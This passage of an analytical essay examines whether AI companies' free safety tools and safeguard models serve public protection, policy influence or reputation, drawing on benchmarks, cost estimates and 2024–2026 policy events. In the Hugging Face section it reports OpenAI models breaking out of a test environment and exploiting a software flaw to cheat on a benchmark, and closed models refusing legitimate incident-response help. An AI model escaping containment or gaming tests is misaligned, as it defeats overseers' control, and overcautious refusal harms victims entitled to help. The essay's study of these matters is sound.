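The AI Alliance also claimed that open development was safer because outsiders could examine the weights and find flaws. To show what its members contributed, it listed a model for analysing satellite data, a family of models for writing code, and Meta's Llama 3, which had more than a million downloads. It named no safeguard model, scanner or other safety tool. Its closest reference to one was a request for exceptions that would let responsible developers release models "with adequate mitigations". When it later supported a veto, the AI Alliance again complained of burdens on open-source development and cited no safety tools.

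Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The association did not use free safety tools in its case against the bill, so that case is no evidence that the tools persuaded him, though other opponents may have used them. Meta was one of the association's founders, and it had released Purple Llama about five months before the association first objected in May. If Meta had built the tools chiefly to argue against regulation, this would have been an obvious place to use them. The association may also have seen that the tools would not help its case much. The bill was concerned with hazardous capabilities, including ones that other people might add to a model later, and those people could leave a content filter uninstalled.

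### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia connected safety tools and policy much more openly when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026. American companies were turning to Chinese open-weight models, which cost much less than the leading American ones. Semafor reported on the day of the launch that the White House was considering limits on access to the Chinese models. The White House had also accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of stealing American technology for its Kimi K3 model. On the Friday before the launch, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies had published a letter in support of open-weight AI, which more than 200 eventually signed.

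The alliance grew quickly. On launch day Axios counted SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies among the founding members. By 9 October, according to Tech.eu, its website listed over 100, and hundreds more were waiting for approval from the Linux Foundation, which by then ran the alliance. By 25 October the launch post listed 122 organisations, including Nvidia, all as "inaugural partners". Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed the letter in July but were not members, and neither was Anthropic.

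NVIDIA described these contributions in the post:

| Contributor | Contribution | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | NOOA, a research framework for building agents | Makes an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit |
| HPE | Work on the identity system SPIFFE/SPIRE | Checks that an agent or service is authorised before it gains access |
| Hugging Face | Safetensors, a file format for model weights | Stops a weights file from running hidden code |
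| IBM and Red Hat | Lightwell | Supplies digitally signed repairs for open-source software |
| Microsoft | MDASH, a scanner that combines several models | Finds software bugs and proves that an attacker could use them |
| SpaceXAI | Grok Build, a coding agent | Writes and edits software |

Nvidia calls only NOOA new. Grok Build is a general coding agent with a loose connection to safety, although others can inspect its code because SpaceXAI published it. The post describes specific contributions from seven of the 122 members. A long membership list is not in itself evidence of shared work, though other members may have contributed without being mentioned.

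Several of the tools, unlike Llama Guard, protect people by defending the possible target of an attack. A bank that uses a scanner such as MDASH to find and repair its bugs is safer from criminals, whether or not their models have filters. This gives the alliance a better answer to deliberate misuse than Meta had in 2024. The answer is still incomplete, because attackers can look for bugs with similar software, and they need to find only one that the bank has not yet repaired. None of these tools would stop someone from using a model to plan a chemical attack or make images of child abuse.

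### What Nvidia asked for

Nvidia called on policymakers to recognise "open models, harnesses and security tooling as defensive assets, not liabilities". A harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools and keeps it on task. Nvidia argued that blanket restrictions on the most capable open models would weaken defenders and leave everyone dependent on a few closed providers. It also asked governments and companies to pay for shared datasets, attack simulators and testing tools, as earlier generations had paid for open-source software.

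This demand groups very different things under one label. Safetensors is almost purely defensive, while a powerful open model can help a defender find and fix a bug or help an attacker find and exploit it. Evidence that the free tools are harmless therefore does little to show that the models are. The limits Washington was considering concerned models, especially Chinese ones, so an official could welcome everything in the table and still want to restrict some open models.

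NVIDIA acknowledged that people can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards, but said that closed models carry risks too. This is a reasonable argument against treating openness as the only problem, but it doesn't show that the risks are equal. NTIA had found in 2024 that safeguards were easier to get around when people had direct access to a model's weights.

Companies rarely say that they released safety tools to influence lawmakers, so critics generally have to infer that motive from commercial interest. In this case, however, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, spoke about the alliance's origins at a conference in Prague in October. Tech.eu reported him as saying that the White House and the legislature were discussing new laws for both open and closed models, and that Nvidia was trying to "get in front of this conversation" and bring some reality to it.

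This is good evidence that influencing regulation was one purpose of the alliance. It is weaker evidence that this was the main purpose, and it doesn't show that the tools were a pretext. A company might want to reach lawmakers early to stop a useful rule, or because it expects them to write a harmful one. Nvidia probably sees no difference between the two, since it sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. When asked whether the alliance was merely symbolic, Weatherford pointed to the number of participants, but he conceded that some of them would ask whether sharing their work was best for their company.

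### Hugging Face and the models that refused

The alliance's best evidence comes from the attack on Hugging Face earlier in July. According to Axios, the intruders were OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw in an attempt to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2 because closed models refused on security grounds to help with the investigation.

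The closed models refused because their safeguards evidently could not distinguish the victim of an attack from another attacker. Records of an attack are full of malicious commands, and a request to explain them looks much the same from either. A deployer that runs its own model can decide which requests to allow and does not have to send sensitive records to another company. In an emergency, these advantages can matter more than the quality of the model.

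The episode shows that safeguards can do harm when the person who controls them is not dealing with the problem directly. This supports the case for tools that deployers can adjust, including safeguard models such as gpt-oss-safeguard. It also counts against the assumption that closed weights keep everyone safe, because the attacking models came from a company that sells mostly closed models.

The Hugging Face incident supports less than NVIDIA claims, however. Hugging Face needed one capable open model and had one. That is a reason not to remove such models from the market, but it is little help in deciding whether the government should test a much stronger model before its developer releases the weights. Closed providers could also solve part of the problem by offering verified security teams a version with fewer restrictions, though the teams would then depend on the provider's approval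 and might still have to share their data. This is also a single incident, at a company with unusually good engineers and a business built on hosting open models, and a small hospital might not have been able to set up GLM 5.2 in time.

The example was also awkward for Washington because GLM 5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face, an American company, had defended itself with the kind of model that the White House was considering limiting, and a narrow rule against Chinese models might have taken that tool away.

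### What Washington did next

On 4 August, eight days after the launch, the White House met the leading technology companies and showed them a plan for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the next day, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the plan exempted open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, drew on American media and added that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities would go to the government for testing before release. The government might still review open-weight models later if they made a breakthrough.

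Officials could have left American open models out of the review even without the free tools. The exemption came a week after Nvidia asked them not to treat open models as a liability, but a plan that was ready to present on 4 August was probably well advanced by 27 July. Axios noted that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had already championed open-weight AI in public. The plan also concentrated on models with the strongest cyber capabilities, and officials may have thought that only closed models had reached that level.

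The officials' reasons would help settle the matter, but the White House did not intend to publish the plan, according to Xinhua, so outsiders cannot check whether it mentions the alliance, open security tools or the attack on Hugging Face. Even if the alliance did win the exemption, it was only from a voluntary test. Companies may not have felt free to skip that test, though, since some people in the industry thought it risky to release a model without the government's review.

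Later decisions do not show that the government has adopted Nvidia's view. In August the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the list left out open-weight AI, and the president's science and technology office still owed a plan for AI. The omission does not restrict open models, but any officials who considered them important defensive assets did not use the list to say so.

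By 18 November the administration had still not restricted Chinese open models. It was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The rule was meant to discourage companies from using the models without restrictions that would anger the industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether many officials supported it.

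Some members of the alliance have a direct interest in the outcome. DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Moonshot AI's Kimi, and SpaceX bought the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which had built one of its models on Kimi, as NDTV also reported. Limits on Chinese models could raise costs for companies like these or force them to rebuild a product. They may sincerely believe that open models help defenders, but they would have reason to oppose such limits even if the alliance had never released a tool.

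## How a release can improve a reputation without much safety work

Customers, investors, journalists and job applicants also form opinions about how seriously a developer takes safety. A free tool can improve those opinions even when no rule is under discussion. Accusations of safety-washing often concern these opinions, though researchers have also defined the term more narrowly.

### From forum use to a statistical test

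People worried about AI risk first used the term "safety-washing" on online forums, by analogy with greenwashing. The classic case of greenwashing is the hotel notice that asks guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and saves the hotel money on laundry. Safety-washing meant misleading people into thinking that a product was safe or that a company prioritized safety. A company might publicize its safety team without giving it much power, or choose whichever idea of safety was most convenient. One objection was that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the right approach to AI safety, so people could accuse anyone whose approach they disliked of safety-washing.

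In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure safetywashing rather than rely on opinion. By the term they meant presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. A larger model may score higher on a test labelled "safety" as well as on mathematics and reasoning, so the company that trained it can advertise progress on safety without having done any safety work.

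To find out which tests allow this, Ren and colleagues first gave each model a capability score. They put the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled the columns so that they were comparable. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the benchmarks, $PC_1$, along which the models differed most. The score of model $i$ is its weighted total:

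$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

For the chat models, this one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in benchmark results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by score on a safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Ren and colleagues found that two common tests of "alignment" with human preferences correlated closely with general capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by a language model, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Both figures are close to the average correlation between ordinary capability benchmarks, which was 0.68. Many other safety benchmarks, though not all, also correlated highly with capability, and the researchers recommended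 that designers of new ones report this correlation. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the individual correlations may have changed since.

The test shows whether a benchmark measures safety separately from capability, so it does not apply directly to released tools such as safeguard models. Adding a safeguard model to a chatbot does not change the chatbot's ability at mathematics. A high correlation with capability would not count against the tool, because if more capable safeguard models catch more harmful text, a deployer that installs one still gets the protection. A useless filter could have a low correlation, which is why Ren and colleagues do not treat a low figure as a sign of quality.

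When a developer turns a general model into a safeguard, its safety work is what the new model can do that the original could not. A fair test would give both models the same policy and the same texts. If the original did equally well, the release would be little more than an old model under a new name. OpenAI chose a harder comparison, testing gpt-oss-safeguard against gpt-5-thinking instead of the free models it was built from. The safeguard won on one test, which suggests that the fine-tuning achieved something.

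### When a release is evidence of commitment

Outsiders cannot see whether a developer is committed to safety, so they have to judge by what it does. An action tells them something only if an uncommitted developer would have found it too expensive. Economists call this costly signalling. Let $R$ be what a better reputation is worth to the developer, $k_c$ the cost of the action to a committed developer, and $k_u$ the cost to an uncommitted one. The action separates the two if

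$$k_c < R < k_u$$

The committed developer then gains by acting, while the uncommitted one would lose. If both costs are below $R$, both developers act and outsiders learn nothing. The action has to cost the uncommitted developer more than the committed one, so a high cost alone is not enough.

Imagine that a better reputation is worth \$5 million. The costs below are invented too.

| Action | Cost to a committed developer | Cost to an uncommitted developer |
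|---|---|---|
| Quickly fine-tune an existing model as a filter and release it | \$0.2 million | \$0.2 million |
| Let outside evaluators test new models and publish the results | \$2 million | \$9 million |

The filter takes a few engineers and some computing time, which cost the same whatever the company's motives. Both kinds of developer will release it. Letting the evaluators in costs either company \$1 million in staff time and access. The committed developer has already fixed most of what they would find, so it expects to spend only another \$1 million on repairs and delays. The uncommitted developer expects to lose \$8 million because it would have to postpone a launch or let customers read about the faults, so only the committed developer will let the evaluators in.

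This result is fragile, because if a good reputation became worth \$10 million, the uncommitted developer would let the evaluators in too. This is a realistic worry when AI companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who thinks the two companies' recent calls for caution seem meant to win over investors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for years.

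The signal also weakens if developers can choose their own evaluators. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's centre for testing AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies were vowing to set their own auditing parameters and pick particular evaluators. Stosz now works for an evaluation laboratory, so he has a stake in the outcome, but his concern is reasonable. An uncommitted developer that could pick a lenient evaluator, or keep the report private, might pay \$2 million instead of \$9 million. Admitting evaluators would then be no stronger a signal of commitment than releasing a filter.

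Committed developers also release tools that cost them little, so a low cost is not a sign of bad faith. The amount of computing power OpenAI was already devoting to safety reasoning in its own products may be better evidence of its motives than the cost of releasing gpt-oss-safeguard. A company that cared only about appearances could have spent less. But OpenAI is the only source for that amount, and the safety reasoning also protects the company from embarrassing failures.

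### Which safety work pays

The same incentives may affect which safety research a company does. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into fields and asked what a company stood to gain from research in each.

Companies have at least three incentives to work on safety. First, a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff, and safer models are less likely to cause a scandal. Second, regulation gives companies a reason to work on whatever the law requires or may soon require, such as explaining an AI system's decisions. Third, some safety research makes the product more useful. For example, companies now train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method that began as a safety technique and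 also makes the answers more helpful.

The largest field was better use of human feedback, with 31 papers. Interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's weights how it reaches its answers, had 19. One paper was about building misbehaving models to study them, and none was about the risks that arise when several AI systems interact. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to become much more interested in either of these last two topics, and thought progress might be slow without outside money.

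The largest field is also close to the area where Ren and colleagues found it hard to tell safety tests from capability tests. The 31 papers were not necessarily capability research presented as safety research, because some of this work is about how to supervise a model whose answers people can no longer judge, and votes on chatbot answers do not measure progress on that. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies preferred safety work that also improves their products.

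Safeguard models serve all three incentives, because a filter can prevent embarrassing answers and help with regulators and sales. If developers choose which tools to release for commercial reasons, there should be many filters and few tools for dangers that have not yet hurt sales. The review cannot test that prediction, because it did not cover Meta or Nvidia and left out anything a company had not written up as a paper, which would exclude many tools. It also set aside the values of companies' staff and leaders, which could produce the same pattern. A sincere safety team with a small budget might well start with safety work that also helps sales, because managers are most likely to approve it.

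### What a release can earn on a scorecard

A study of the White House's voluntary AI commitments gives some idea of how much credit a company can get for releasing a tool. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, scores the 16 companies that accepted the commitments, 15 in 2023 and Apple in 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

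Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 results, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came first with 25 points, Apple came last with 4, and the average was 16.

One indicator was whether a company advanced AI safety research, and 12 of the 16 companies met it. Apple met it by publishing papers, and Amazon by developing and sharing tools to implement safeguards, prevent harmful content and run safety evaluations. Microsoft qualified because its Azure cloud division released safety tooling, and Meta qualified for a combination of tools and published research. Adobe's research on fairness did not count as safety research. Inflection's membership in an industry working group on safety did not count either, because the company showed no contribution of its own.

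A company could therefore earn one point out of 30 for a release, as much as it could earn for a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights.

Another indicator covered whether a company empowered its trust and safety team. To earn the point, the company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Wang and colleagues acknowledged Meta's work on Purple Llama, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard, but gave Meta no point because they found no evidence about the team that monitors its risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. The scorecard thus separated making safety tools from empowering safety staff, which is the distinction behind the forum complaint about teams that exist mainly for publicity.

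The point for safety research was easy to earn partly because the White House had not defined it. The companies had made only a general promise to advance such research, and Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Because they also relied entirely on what companies disclose, a confidential security project may earn nothing, however much good it does, whereas a free tool is public from the first day.

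None of this shows that a company released a tool to score well in the study, which came later. But the commitments were in place by July 2023, and Meta cited them when it launched Purple Llama that December.

### Whether tools replaced other safety work

Besides helping a company argue against rules, a release might replace other safety work. Critics who suspect this can point to the July 2026 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, and Mistral came last with an F.

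The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason to treat the grades with some caution. The finding about pledges is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

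Meta, Google and OpenAI have all released safeguard models in recent years. Competition could explain both these releases and the retreat from more demanding safety commitments. A company afraid of falling behind will not want to promise to stop alone, and it may also give away a filter to win customers from a rival, as some people suspected OpenAI of doing to Anthropic. Dropping a pledge also doesn't free any engineers to build a filter. The two changes could have happened in the same years without either causing the other.

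A release could displace other safety work by taking its staff or computing power. To detect this, outsiders would need figures for each safety project over several years before and after the release, along with a list of the projects the company cancelled. Suppose a developer has 60 people testing its most capable models. A year after it sets up a team of 15 to build free tools, 45 testers remain. If the 15 came from the testing group and nobody replaced them, the tools displaced testing. If the developer hired 15 new people and lost a quarter of its testers in company-wide cuts, the tools probably did not displace testing. A single figure for "safety spending" would not distinguish the two cases. Comparing the developer with a similar one that released no tools would also help show whether testing teams were shrinking anyway.

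Free safety tools, such as filters, could also do harm by making a company look responsible, because it may then lose less goodwill when it abandons a pledge. The experts who graded the companies showed little sign of being swayed this way. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but the Future of Life Institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework and rewards for people who report catastrophic risks, and lists no free tool among Meta's progress. The index has no separate indicator for releasing one. Customers and officials have less time to study a company's record and might be easier to impress. Surveys could test this by asking people to rate the same company with and without a mention of its tools.

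The pledges are weak signals because a company that promises to pause gives up nothing unless it later has to keep the promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but according to the Future of Life Institute, this would apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and on verifiable terms. An uncommitted developer could agree to that with little risk of ever having to stop.

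A company can also do more than it promises. By late September OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, as a spokesperson reminded the Associated Press, which was more than its weakened pledge would have led outsiders to expect. The Future of Life Institute had concluded in July that companies' stated commitments were an unreliable guide to their practice.

### Reputation as a reward

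Defenders of the releases can reply that there is nothing wrong with earning a good reputation through useful work. A restaurant that cleans its kitchen to get a better hygiene rating still has a clean kitchen. If public praise persuades a developer to supply a safeguard that the market would not have paid for, the public gains some protection and gives up very little.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, relies on the same mechanism. It hopes that making safety practices visible and comparable will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that more than half of the companies had answered, after almost no interest at first. Tegmark has an obvious reason to think the index works, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.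 But critics who want companies to care about their reputation for safety cannot also treat that concern as proof of bad faith.

The reply is sound as long as credit depends on how much protection a tool provides. A developer may sometimes get too little credit. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own, since organisations that use its open-weight models can build in whatever safety controls they need. A grade for Mistral's own practices would not capture whether those organisations do so.

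Other developers may get too much credit, because people notice a release straight away and may never find out how well the tool works. An excellent filter and a mediocre one earn the same point on a yes-or-no indicator. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own disclosures, so an independent test showing that a tool missed most attacks would not have lowered its developer's score.

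## What smaller deployers gain, and where the tools can mislead them

A small deployer's users may suffer if a safety tool fails, whereas the compilers of a scorecard lose nothing. The deployer often has difficulty finding out beforehand how well the tool works. Small organisations are also central to the public-benefit explanation. How much a free tool helps them depends on how much work and expense it leaves to them, and on how well it handles their users' messages.

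### What a free safeguard leaves to the deployer

A free safeguard saves a deployer most of the work of labelling examples and training its own model. The deployer still has to supply the hardware or pay a host, write a policy, connect the safeguard to its product, and have someone review doubtful cases.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy the deployer writes but comes without one, which is easy to overlook. *AprielGuard* (2025), which compares several safeguard models, needed a policy of its own before it could test this one. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, but a debt-advice charity would have to start more or less from scratch.

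Connecting the safeguard can also take longer than expected. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. It describes a field where tools duplicate each other and often don't work together, which adds to development time. This is a particular problem for users of open models, because most closed models that companies offer online already include some filters. A small company that rents a closed model therefore gains less from a free safeguard than one that runs an open model itself.

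### Screening 20,000 messages a day

A hobby forum whose members post 20,000 messages a day, or 7.3 million a year, could screen them with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two models, rented from a hosting company. OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* listed a price in May 2026 of \$0.075 per million input tokens and \$0.30 per million output tokens. In August, Sim's model directory showed the hosting company Groq charging the same.

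The policy counts as input, and the forum has to send it with every message. If the policy takes up 1,000 tokens (about a page and a half), the average message 100, and the model's reasoning and verdict 200, the cost of one message in dollars is

$$\frac{1{,}100 \times 0.075 + 200 \times 0.30}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00014$$

That comes to about \$1,040 a year. A forum that tries to cover every case in a 4,000-token policy would pay about \$2,700, because it is charged for the whole policy 7.3 million times a year. Groq's *Day Zero Support for OpenAI Open Safety Model* advertises a discount of up to 50 per cent on a policy that the customer sends repeatedly. The full discount would reduce the \$1,040 bill to about \$770.

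The token counts are guesses, but measured costs are similar. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems that screen the inputs and outputs of AI models and recorded what each cost to run. The table scales those costs to the forum's 7.3 million messages.

| Option | Cost a year | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, hosted | about \$570 | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 s |
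| GPT-5.2, OpenAI's paid general model | about \$3,600 | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s |
| Llama Guard 4, hosted | about \$370 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s |
| OpenAI's moderation service | free | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 s |

GPT-5.2 caught nearly the same share of harmful requests as gpt-oss-safeguard at about six times the price. The forum would save roughly \$3,000 a year by choosing the free model. That helps, but it hardly determines whether a small business can afford protection. The forum could also use OpenAI's moderation service for free if it tolerated more mistakes and accepted OpenAI's categories.

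If the forum ran the model itself, members' messages would stay off other companies' servers, but it would cost much more. Waibl and colleagues' figures for locally run models imply a price of about \$2.40 an hour for an H100, the Nvidia processor they used. Renting one around the clock would cost about \$21,000 a year, though at half a second per message it would be busy for less than three hours a day. A cheaper processor might be enough, especially for a smaller safeguard. The smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters, and in its strict mode it caught 92.7 per cent of the harmful requests.

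Building its own classifier would be the most expensive way for the forum to start. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) paid the people who labelled the data for *SEA-SafeguardBench* \$18 an hour. At that rate, having two people label 20,000 messages, each spending a minute per message, would cost \$12,000. If an engineer's time adds another \$8,000, the total would equal 19 years of payments for the hosted model. A platform with 100 times as many messages would pay about \$104,000 a year for hosting, so it could recover the \$20,000 in about ten weeks if its own classifier cost little to run. The free model is worth most to organisations with few messages, as the public-benefit explanation would predict.

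None of these options includes human review, which could easily cost more than the model. If 1 per cent of the forum's messages break its rules, a safeguard that catches 89 per cent of them will flag 178 a day. A moderator who earns \$18 an hour and spends a minute on each would cost about \$19,500 a year. If the safeguard also flags 1 per cent of the harmless messages, the moderator has another 198 a day to read, and the cost rises to about \$41,000.

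The false-alarm rate of zero in the table does not rule this out. Waibl and colleagues used 300 harmless requests, too few to distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 1 per cent. The forum could save money by hiding flagged posts automatically and reviewing only complaints, but at a rate of 1 per cent it would wrongly hide almost 200 posts a day.

### OpenAI's figures and warnings

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) says that gpt-oss-safeguard takes so much time and computing power that it is hard to run on all of a platform's content. It also suggests considering a trained classifier, particularly for more complex risks.

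OpenAI sometimes runs its internal model, Safety Reasoner, in the background to avoid delays in its own products. The hobby forum could do this too, by publishing a message immediately and removing it a second later if the model flags it. This would not suit a telephone helpline, which cannot take back what a caller has already heard.

OpenAI tested the models on several policies at once, counting an answer as wrong if it misjudged any of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3 per cent and the smaller 43.6. These scores understate how accurately the models judge a single policy. For example, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 44 per cent of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so a deployer can't calculate the accuracy on a single one from these scores.

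The same test included the general models that OpenAI fine-tuned to make the safeguards. The smaller scored 32.1 per cent and the larger 32.5, so the fine-tuning made a substantial difference. Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI did not release, scored 52.2 per cent. On two public datasets, however, the released models scored within about two points of Safety Reasoner, so OpenAI does not seem to have released a much worse version.

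A deployer might also trust the model's explanations too much. The reasoning that comes with each verdict helps a moderator see why gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a post, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include invented content and may not reflect the deployer's policy. A moderator who reads a fluent explanation of a rule the forum doesn't have could easily approve the wrong decision.

### Who uses the tools

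Download counts are the easiest evidence of use to find, but among the weakest. Hugging Face's monthly figures, which put Llama Guard 4 far ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard, count copies of files. A hosting company might download a model once and run it for 500 small websites, while a single bank's automated tests download it 3,000 times. The hobby forum would not be counted, because it rents the model. The figures also don't show how large an organisation is or whether it ever put the model into a product.

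The number of hosts is not a much better measure of demand. CloudPrice, a price-comparison site, lists five companies that offer gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. A host would probably not keep a model that nobody paid for, but adding one costs it little, and Groq had this one ready on the day of release, before it could have known how many customers wanted it.

Research papers provide firmer evidence because they describe what somebody did with a tool. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used the larger gpt-oss-safeguard to judge how seven open models answered 362,100 prompts each, about 2.5 million answers in all. Many of the prompts were harmful requests in 44 languages. The researchers could not have paid people to read that many answers, so the release was evidently useful to them, though they are not a small business with a chatbot.

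Other developers have built on the released models. SingGuard-NSFA is a free set of guardrails for AI agents, and its developers have made small classifiers that other safeguard models can use too. Each classifier recognises a new kind of threat from the numbers that the existing model computes while reading a text, so nobody has to retrain the model.

According to Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA*, adding this to Llama Guard 3 raised its score by 17.6 points on a multilingual test of threats in users' requests, and by less than ten points on two other tests. These are the developers' own results, from an experiment rather than a product in use. But outsiders could not have done this with a closed model, so it is good evidence that publishing the weights lets other people improve a tool. Help Net Security also calls Llama Guard 3 the most widely downloaded content-safety model, without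 giving a number.

The clearest commercial example is Quickium, the Brazilian company that used Llama Guard 3 to label prompts for training its own, much smaller classifiers. This saved a lot of labelling, but a company that can train classifiers would probably have had some protection without Llama Guard.

Surveys could fill this gap if they asked small organisations what they run. In 2024, Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed members of the AI Alliance, the association that Meta and IBM founded, about trust and safety. They received 110 responses, about half of them from large companies. Respondents rated the importance of safety for their applications at about 8 out of 10 on average, and gave legal, regulatory and customer concerns as their main reasons.

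Two thirds of the organisations had not come across a use of AI that was too risky to deploy. This weakens the idea that free safeguards win their developers a lot of new business, since risk had not been stopping most of these organisations from deploying AI. However, members of an association for open AI are an unusual group, and staff from Meta and IBM helped to write the report.

The evidence for small organisations is mostly expert opinion. Vasilios Mavroudis, a principal research scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, told Nolan that the community seemed to have received gpt-oss-safeguard well. He thought it was "probably also a useful tool for small enterprises" that could not train such a model themselves. The cost example supports his view that the tool would suit such companies, but it doesn't show how many have installed it.

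None of these sources measures harm prevented, and accuracy scores are a poor substitute. If a chatbot already refuses 95 of every 100 harmful requests, adding a safeguard that catches 89 per cent of such requests can prevent at most five harmful answers. It will prevent fewer if the requests that fool the chatbot also tend to fool the safeguard. The safeguard would do more good on the hobby forum, where people write the messages and nothing else screens them.

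### Tests outside the developers' own data

A deployer that has installed a safeguard may believe it is better protected than it is. When Spisak and colleagues asked what the field most needed, respondents put better safety tests first because they did not trust the existing ones. They had good reason, since a safeguard's score can depend heavily on the dataset. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 on six English datasets. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. Llama Guard 3 scored 99.5 on one dataset and 53.8 on another, and a developer could truthfully quote either figure. The paper promotes its own safeguard, which has the highest average score.

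Waibl and colleagues took more care than most to avoid favouring a vendor. None of them works for a company that sells safeguards, and the UK's AI Security Institute supported the work with a grant. For the main test they put together 1,100 clearly harmful requests in 11 categories, plus the 300 harmless ones. They wrote some of the harmful requests, took others from existing datasets and generated the rest with a model.

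That last step nearly spoiled the result. A small Mistral model scored about 97 per cent in the first run, but the researchers noticed that the model they had used to generate the requests was also a version of a Mistral model. After another model reworded the generated requests, the Mistral model's score fell to 94 per cent, while no other system's score changed much. A developer that tests its safeguard on text from its own models could unintentionally gain the same advantage.

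In the final results, the free safeguards caught between 18.3 per cent of harmful requests (the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma) and 94.9 per cent (Qwen3Guard), so a deployer's choice of safeguard matters far more than the fee. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 89 per cent, which supports OpenAI's claims reasonably well on data that OpenAI had not chosen. The general model it came from caught only 61.9 per cent, although it gave no verdict on about a fifth of the requests and worked from different instructions.

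Llama Guard 4 scored a disappointing 70.4 per cent. Part of the gap may reflect a different idea of harm. One test request, for example, was for a plan to take credit for a colleague's work, which a deployer might not want to block. But that does not explain the result for hate speech, of which Llama Guard 4 caught only 42 per cent.

A safeguard's average score can mislead even when the safeguard is good. gpt-oss-safeguard caught more than 97 per cent of requests about cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but only 71 per cent of hate speech, which a forum is likely to see far more often. OpenAI's free moderation service caught 76 per cent of the hate speech. With only 100 examples, that difference could be due to chance, but a forum whose main problem was hate speech would have no obvious reason to pay for gpt-oss-safeguard. A carefully written policy on hate speech might change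 that.

Another independent test gave a much worse result for the Qwen3Guard model that led Waibl's table. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten released safeguards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0 per cent on the public prompts to 33.8 per cent on the new ones.

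Young suspects that the models had seen the public prompts in training. That may be part of the reason, but Waibl and colleagues also wrote new requests, and Qwen3Guard did well in their test. The more important difference is probably that their requests were plain, while most of Young's were attempts to get past a safeguard. Qwen3Guard seems to filter open requests well and disguised ones poorly. A deployer that had read only one of the two papers would badly misjudge it.

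### Other languages and local rules

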